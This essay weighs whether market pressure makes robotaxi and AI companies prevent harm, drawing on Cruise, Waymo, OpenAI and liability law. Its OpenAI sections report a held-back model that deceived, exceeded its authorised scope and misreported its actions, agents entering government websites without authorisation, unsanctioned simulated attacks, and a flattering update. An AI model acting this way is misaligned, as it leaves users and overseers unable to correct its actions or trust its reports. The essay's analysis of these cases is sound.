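In August 2023, California let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. General Motors (GM) owned Cruise, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, owns Waymo. On the night of 2 October, a human driver hit a woman crossing Market Street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked, ran over her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact and made the car pull over, as its designers had chosen for that case. The woman was still underneath, and the car dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

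Cruise's staff showed officials a video the next day. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) later said the footage it saw had ended when the car first stopped, and that nobody had mentioned the dragging. Cruise replied that it had shown the full video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, concluded in January 2024 that staff had tried to play all of it but had trouble with their internet connection. The staff didn't tell the officials what they might have missed, although more than 100 employees already knew about the dragging.

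The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and Cruise stopped its driverless cars nationwide two days later. Its chief executive resigned in November, and in December it laid off about a quarter of its staff. The legal penalties were small by comparison. Cruise paid $112,500 to California's utilities commission, $1.5 million to the federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, and a $500,000 criminal fine for filing a false report. News reports put its settlement with the woman at $8–12 million. These payments total about $14 million at most, while GM had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise by December 2024, when it stopped funding the robotaxi business.

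GM blamed the cost of expanding and growing competition. Both reasons are plausible, since Cruise had been losing billions of dollars a year, but competition had grown partly because Cruise carried no passengers in driverless cars during those fourteen months. So the accident and Cruise's handling of it probably helped end the company, though customers had little to do with that. The injured woman was not a passenger, and the service ended because officials withdrew a permit, partly over what Cruise had failed to tell them.

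The self-driving industry survived, and Waymo grew from about 10,000 paid rides a week in mid-2023 to 100,000 in August 2024. Uber's rivals had also carried on after one of its test cars killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in March 2018, though Uber itself sold its self-driving division in 2020. This outcome is less dramatic than Russell predicted, but it supports his wider argument better, since a careful company can gain from a careless one's failure.

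### KitKat and Waymo's growth

On 27 October 2025, a Waymo car in San Francisco ran over KitKat, a tabby who lived in a corner shop and whom neighbours called the mayor of 16th Street. Waymo said the cat had darted under the car as it pulled away. Security footage that the *New York Times* later obtained shows a woman crouching beside the stationary car to coax him out before it drove off. A human driver who saw her would probably have waited, even without seeing the cat.

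Neighbours built a shrine, and Jackie Fielder, a city supervisor, called for a law letting each county's voters decide whether to allow driverless cars. Waymo kept its permits. At the time it had about 2,500 cars in five metropolitan areas. By 1 September 2026 it was operating in 13, according to *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026). Its fleet had reached 4,488 by late November.

Waymo's rides also grew, from about 250,000 paid rides a week nationwide in spring 2025 to about 357,000 driverless rides a week in California alone in September 2026. That was its busiest month in the state so far, as Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*.

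These figures are weaker evidence against Russell than they look. KitKat belonged to a shopkeeper, so the passengers who pay Waymo lost nothing. Human drivers also kill cats every day, so people could see his death as an ordinary road accident, which they could not do if a robot roasted the family pet.

Waymo can also point to a good safety record. By its own analysis of 127 million driverless miles up to September 2025, its cars had about 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers would have had in the same places. Riders and officials may reasonably tolerate some failures from a service that prevents many serious crashes.

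### School buses, traffic cones and police officers

Waymo's later troubles have mostly come from regulators:

| Date | Problem | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Cars drove past stopped school buses | Recall |
| June 2026 | Cars drove past closed ramps into construction sites | Recall of nearly 4,000 cars |
| 6 November 2026 | Cars were still passing school buses | Federal inquiry covering 2,895 cars |
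| 17 November 2026 | Cars had trouble in construction zones on Highway 101 | California ordered Waymo off its freeways |
| Late November 2026 | Cars entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals | Two recalls, covering all 4,488 cars |

A recall of this kind is usually a software update, which is much cheaper than bringing cars back to a garage but may not solve the problem. Waymo had finished installing its school bus fix by 17 November 2025, and NHTSA found that most of the reported incidents came after that date, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, an entry in a registry of AI incidents. Waymo reported no collisions in its original filing.

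The fix may still have helped, despite that finding. If there were 20 incidents in 1 million encounters with school buses before the fix and 30 in 6 million afterwards, most incidents would have come after the fix, but the rate would have fallen from 20 per million to 5. People may also have reported more incidents once they knew about the problem. Still, parents expect a car to stop for every school bus, and a company that says it has fixed the fault invites them to rely on that.

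The construction recall in June (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*) did not end that problem either. In November the DMV called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard" (KTVU, 2026, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*). By then, its cars had entered closed freeway lanes 11 times. Waymo had no final remedy and was keeping its cars off freeways until it had one (Hale, 2026, *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*). It issued a second recall that month, over police signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

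Losing the freeways hurts Waymo because long trips become slower and less attractive. The penalty again came from officials. California's record September came before the order, so it doesn't show how passengers will respond.

As with the half-built spaceship, the problem is understanding what things are for. A car can be excellent at avoiding collisions and still misunderstand the purpose of a row of cones, a stop arm or a police officer's raised hand. Waymo has a strong commercial reason to fix this and years of driving data, but it was still struggling in late 2026.

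### The model OpenAI held back

OpenAI's case is different because the company gave up a personal assistant before any customer could complain about it. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that it had shown high levels of deception and would go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that it did worse than the previous model on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within the scope its user had authorised and one of whether it accurately reported its actions.

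Both faults would be serious in a personal agent. A user who gives an agent access to their email and payment details relies on it to follow instructions and to report when it hasn't. If the agent hides what it did, the user can't correct it, and its maker loses feedback it needs.

The Associated Press described the decision as a delay (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*), while others reported that OpenAI had scrapped the model. Both are partly right, because OpenAI dropped that release but said it would keep using the same base model for later versions of GPT-6.

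The day after the cancellation, OpenAI gave customers an alternative by launching GPT-6.1 Sol at its developer conference. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* describes the model as nearly as intelligent as GPT-6 Astra, the best model then on sale, at a fifth of the price. On 17 November, fifty days after the cancellation, the company released GPT-6.2 Astra. It cost 20% less than GPT-6 Astra and scored 5.2 points higher on a test of professional work, according to Rojas (2026) in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*.

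The episode gives some support to Russell's commercial argument, because OpenAI evidently thought that selling a deceptive agent would hurt it more than disappointing its customers for a few weeks. But OpenAI gave up unusually little, and it also had to worry about people other than its customers. A week earlier, it had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its agents had entered government websites without authorisation. AI executives were also due at the White House the day after the announcement.

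OpenAI also faced commercial pressure in the opposite direction. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) points out that some users responded to the cancellation by promising to switch to Anthropic's models. If they did, OpenAI lost customers for being cautious. GPT-6 Astra stayed on sale, although Britain's AI Security Institute reported on the day of the cancellation that the model had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations, more often than earlier OpenAI models. Jackson thinks OpenAI made the right decision, but that governments should make such decisions instead of companies with a financial interest in them.

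### Lawsuits and a billion users

By then, people who said ChatGPT had harmed them were already suing OpenAI. Florida sued the company in June 2026, and eight other states' attorneys general followed on 14 October. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, although it encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) counts more than a dozen private suits over alleged harms. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections".

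Meanwhile, ChatGPT kept growing. It had over 800 million weekly users in October 2025. In its *DevDay 2026 Recap*, published in late September, OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users across its products. The two counts don't cover exactly the same products, but the increase is too large for that to matter much.

The October suits came after the second count, so we can't tell from it whether they put anyone off. But the private suits had been in the news for a year, and new customers far outnumbered any they drove away. People may still care about the complaints, but most users have never seen ChatGPT do anything like what they describe, and each has to decide whether it is useful to them. Even if a million people had left in protest, OpenAI would have lost less than 0.1% of its users.

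An attorney general can seek a penalty for harm across a whole state, which a scattered group of victims can't do. But the courts haven't yet decided whether the allegations are true, and if they are, any penalty will come years after the first injuries.

### Which harms a company pays for

A simple calculation shows why these cases turned out so differently. Suppose a flaw in a company's home robots does $500,000 worth of harm a year, and fixing it would cost $300,000. The fix is worthwhile for society. The company, though, will compare its cost with the part of the harm that it ends up paying for:

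cost to the company = harm × n × t × s

Here n is the probability that the victims notice the harm, and t is the probability that they can trace it to the product if they do. The last factor, s, is the fraction of their loss that they can then make the company bear, by leaving, suing or warning others. If the company cares only about money, it fixes the flaw when n × t × s is above 300,000/500,000, or 60%. With some invented figures:

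| Harm | n | t | s | Cost to the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot cooks its owner's cat | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | $400,000 |
| Its noise keeps the neighbours awake | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | $45,000 |
| Its cleaning spray slowly worsens a child's asthma | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | $40,000 |
| Its flattery helps its owner fall out with a sister | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | $5,000 |

Of these harms, only the one to the cat gives the maker a strong commercial reason to prevent it. The cat's owner is the customer and knows at once which machine to blame, whereas each of the other harms falls on someone other than the customer or is hard to trace.

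The neighbours notice the noise, but they aren't the robot maker's customers, so they can't respond by taking their business elsewhere. Waymo's empty cars are a real example. Hubbard reports that Waymo's cars now drive nearly half their miles in California without a passenger. Other drivers have to share the road with those cars, but they aren't paying fares that they could withhold.

Slow harms are hard to trace because many other things could have caused them. Harms that people enjoy are even harder to trace because the victims may defend the product, as some users did when OpenAI took away a model whose flattery they liked. A company that learned only from its sales figures would have a reason to make that last robot more flattering.

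The factor s can also be far greater than 1. Cruise's failure cost GM vastly more than any court would have awarded the injured woman. Penalties that large can make companies too cautious to offer products that would prevent accidents. If Waymo's figures are right, closing every robotaxi service after one terrible crash would probably lead to more injuries.

### What liability changes

Liability law can raise both t and s. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member countries to adopt it. It makes clear that software, including AI, counts as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. People who didn't buy the product can also claim, so a pedestrian injured by a delivery robot could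 claim against its maker.

Two other changes matter especially for AI. The first is that courts can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume that a product was defective if the company refuses. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The second change is that the maker remains responsible for software updates it controls. If an update taught a towel-folding robot to use the oven, the maker couldn't escape liability by arguing that the robot was safe when it left the factory.

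If these rules raised t from 0.2 to 0.7 and s from 0.8 to 1 in the asthma example, the company's cost would rise from $40,000 to 0.5 × 0.7 × $500,000 = $175,000. That is more than four times as much, but still less than the $300,000 fix, because half the victims never notice. Courts could raise the company's cost to the full $500,000 by multiplying damages by 1/0.35, or about 2.9. American courts sometimes award punitive damages, which can have this effect, but European courts mostly stick to compensation.

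The directive also covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised harm to mental health, and damage to private property or data. It might cover an illness caused by a chatbot, but it would not cover a needless quarrel that a chatbot talked its user into, or annoyance that a robot caused the neighbours.

Many courts treat a pet as property and award little more than its market price, which for an elderly rescue cat is close to nothing. Damages for the half-built spaceship would be even lower, since the child still has all the bricks. In both cases the court would leave out sentimental value, which Russell's robot also failed to account for. Makers would therefore have more to fear from bad publicity than from damages.

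In the United States, lawyers still argue about whether a chatbot is a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a mother's product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI proceed, but this early ruling doesn't settle the question for other courts. British law is also unclear about software that people download rather than buy on a disc. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists "inadequate liability and redress mechanisms" among ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety.

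### How far to rely on the market

The best argument for relying on commercial incentives is that companies see most failures first and can respond fastest. OpenAI withdrew its flattering update within days and held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own test results. NHTSA opened its second school bus inquiry almost a year after Waymo installed the fix. Companies also know their products far better than any regulator, and competition rewards those that use this knowledge to please their customers.

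But a company that pays heavily for visible failures can save money either by preventing them or by hiding them. Suppose admitting a failure costs $100 million, and getting caught hiding it costs $300 million. Hiding it is then cheaper on average whenever the chance of discovery is below one in three. Cruise's silence was a bad bet, because the DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency and had the full video within two weeks. An AI company whose agent misbehaves inside the company's own computers may be much less likely to get caught.

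Harsher punishment therefore works best when outsiders can find out what happened. The Commons committee wants incident reporting to be compulsory and independent experts to verify companies' safety claims. These measures would strengthen market pressure as well as the law, since customers can't avoid a dangerous product if they don't know it is dangerous.

Customers and courts can do little about a disaster that costs more than the company responsible can pay. Suppose a start-up with €20 million in assets could spend €1 million to remove a 1% chance of causing €1 billion of damage. The precaution would prevent €10 million of harm on average. But the start-up can't lose more than it owns, so its expected loss without the precaution is only €200,000, and it saves money by taking the risk.

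Compulsory insurance would help, because an insurer covering the whole €1 billion would charge at least €10 million unless the start-up took the precaution. But insurers need some idea of the probabilities, and nobody has a record of past losses for a new kind of AI. The committee suggests adding a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. It also wants developers to produce evidence of safety before release, and the government to have the power to stop them. This is close to the aircraft-style certification that Russell has called for.
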